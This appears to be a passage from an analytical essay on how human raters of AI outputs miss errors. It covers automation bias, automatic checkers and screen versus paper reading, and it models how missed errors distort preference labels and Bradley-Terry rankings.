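Misplaced trust in the agent led the experts to misjudge four claims, which is 2.8% of the total but 17% of the 23 claims where they had been right and the agent wrong. The agent also didn't help with the 16 claims that both had misjudged, because in this procedure an expert revisits a claim only when the agent disagrees.

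These experts had reason to be careful, because Huang and colleagues had warned them that the agent could be wrong and had not told them how good it was. A rater with 15 minutes for a task might accept its verdicts more readily. Also, no group looked at the claims again without the agent's help, so part of the gain could come from the second look.

Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The difference between screen and paper reading hardly matters if a rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict.

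Automatic flags can also show people where to look. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted and found five errors. One answer gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute instead of 170. Of the claims that a second AI judge had disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen claims. These percentages are consistent with three errors in 11 claims and two in 89, so they are rough estimates.

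It would be efficient to review the disputed claims first, but risky to stop there. An estimated 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. Together with the other two rates, this implies that only about 4% of accepted claims were disputed and that they contained about a third of the errors, so a person who checked only those claims would miss the other two thirds.

Automatic checkers also miss errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested several AI systems on 100 errors planted in research papers. All of the systems struggled with errors of omission, and seven of the planted errors went undetected. The test did not measure false alarms, which take up a rater's time. ScientistCrew's checker accepted an overly broad claim about linear classifiers, the same kind of error that people found in the finished papers.

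A model may also flag different passages than people would. In *Real-World Summarization*, Google's Gemma 3 model marked only 85 passages, and its agreement with one human annotator was less than half the agreement between the two human annotators.

Some annotation tools show raters possible errors from the start. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), experts saw a model's proposed errors in red and accepted, edited or rejected them. They could also inspect everything else, but the red marks may have drawn their attention away from unmarked errors. Testing this would require a second group that checks the same material without the red marks.

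### How missed errors change the labels

Suppose that a rater has to label one of two outputs as better, and that they are equally good except that one contains a serious error. The rater finds it with probability p and then chooses the other output. A rater who misses it has no reason to prefer either and picks at random. The flawed output wins, and the label is wrong, with probability

(1 − p) / 2

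The table applies this formula to detection rates from three proofreading studies.

| Study | Found on paper | Found on screen | Wrong labels on paper | Wrong labels on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziefle | 78.1% | 73.2% | 11.0% | 13.4% |
| Shibata and colleagues | 60% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Köpper | No significant difference | No significant difference | No change | No change |

Raising p from 60% to 80% would cut the share of wrong labels from 20% to 10%. This is about as large as the gain in accuracy among Huang's experts after they saw the first agent's verdicts.

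Every wrong label in this example favours the flawed output, so the mistakes do not cancel out. The sound output still wins most comparisons, but by a smaller margin than it should. *Deep Research Comparator* ranks agents with the Bradley-Terry model, which measures the gap between two competitors by the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. Here, that gap is

ln((1 + p) / (1 − p))

With Ziefle's rates, the gap falls 11%, from 2.10 on paper to 1.87 on screen. Collecting more votes would make the on-screen estimate more precise but would not correct the reduction.

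Taking a majority vote on each comparison would reduce wrong ratings, as long as raters miss errors independently. If each rater is wrong with probability w, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3w² − 2w³. With Ziefle's rates, this is 3.3% on paper and 4.9% on screen. The benefit is smaller if an error is so plausible that all three raters tend to miss it.

The basic formula also assumes that raters never see a serious error in the sound output. Suppose they do so with probability f, independently of whether they find the real one, and choose at random if they think both outputs are flawed. The probability of a wrong label becomes

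(1 − p + f) / 2

If reading on screen lowers raters' detection rate and false alarm rate by the same amount, the share of wrong labels does not change. A drop in the detection rate therefore does harm only to the extent that it exceeds the drop in the false alarm rate.

Persuasive writing widens the difference between paper and screen. Suppose the flawed output is also the more confident one, and raters who miss the error choose it 70% of the time. With no false alarms, Ziefle's rates then give 15.3% wrong labels on paper and 18.8% on screen, so the difference grows from about 2.4 percentage points to 3.4.

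Reading on screen adds wrong labels only when one output has a serious error and the other does not. If this is true of one comparison in ten, the basic formula with Ziefle's rates gives about 25 more wrong labels per 10,000 comparisons on screen than on paper. Real outputs also differ in other ways, so a rater who finds an error may still prefer the flawed output because it is more useful overall.

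The most doubtful assumption is that detection rates from proofreading apply to raters. Ziefle's readers looked for misspellings and Shibata's for changed words. Raters look for false or unsupported claims in longer texts, often with a search engine, and nobody has measured how p differs between screen and paper for that task.
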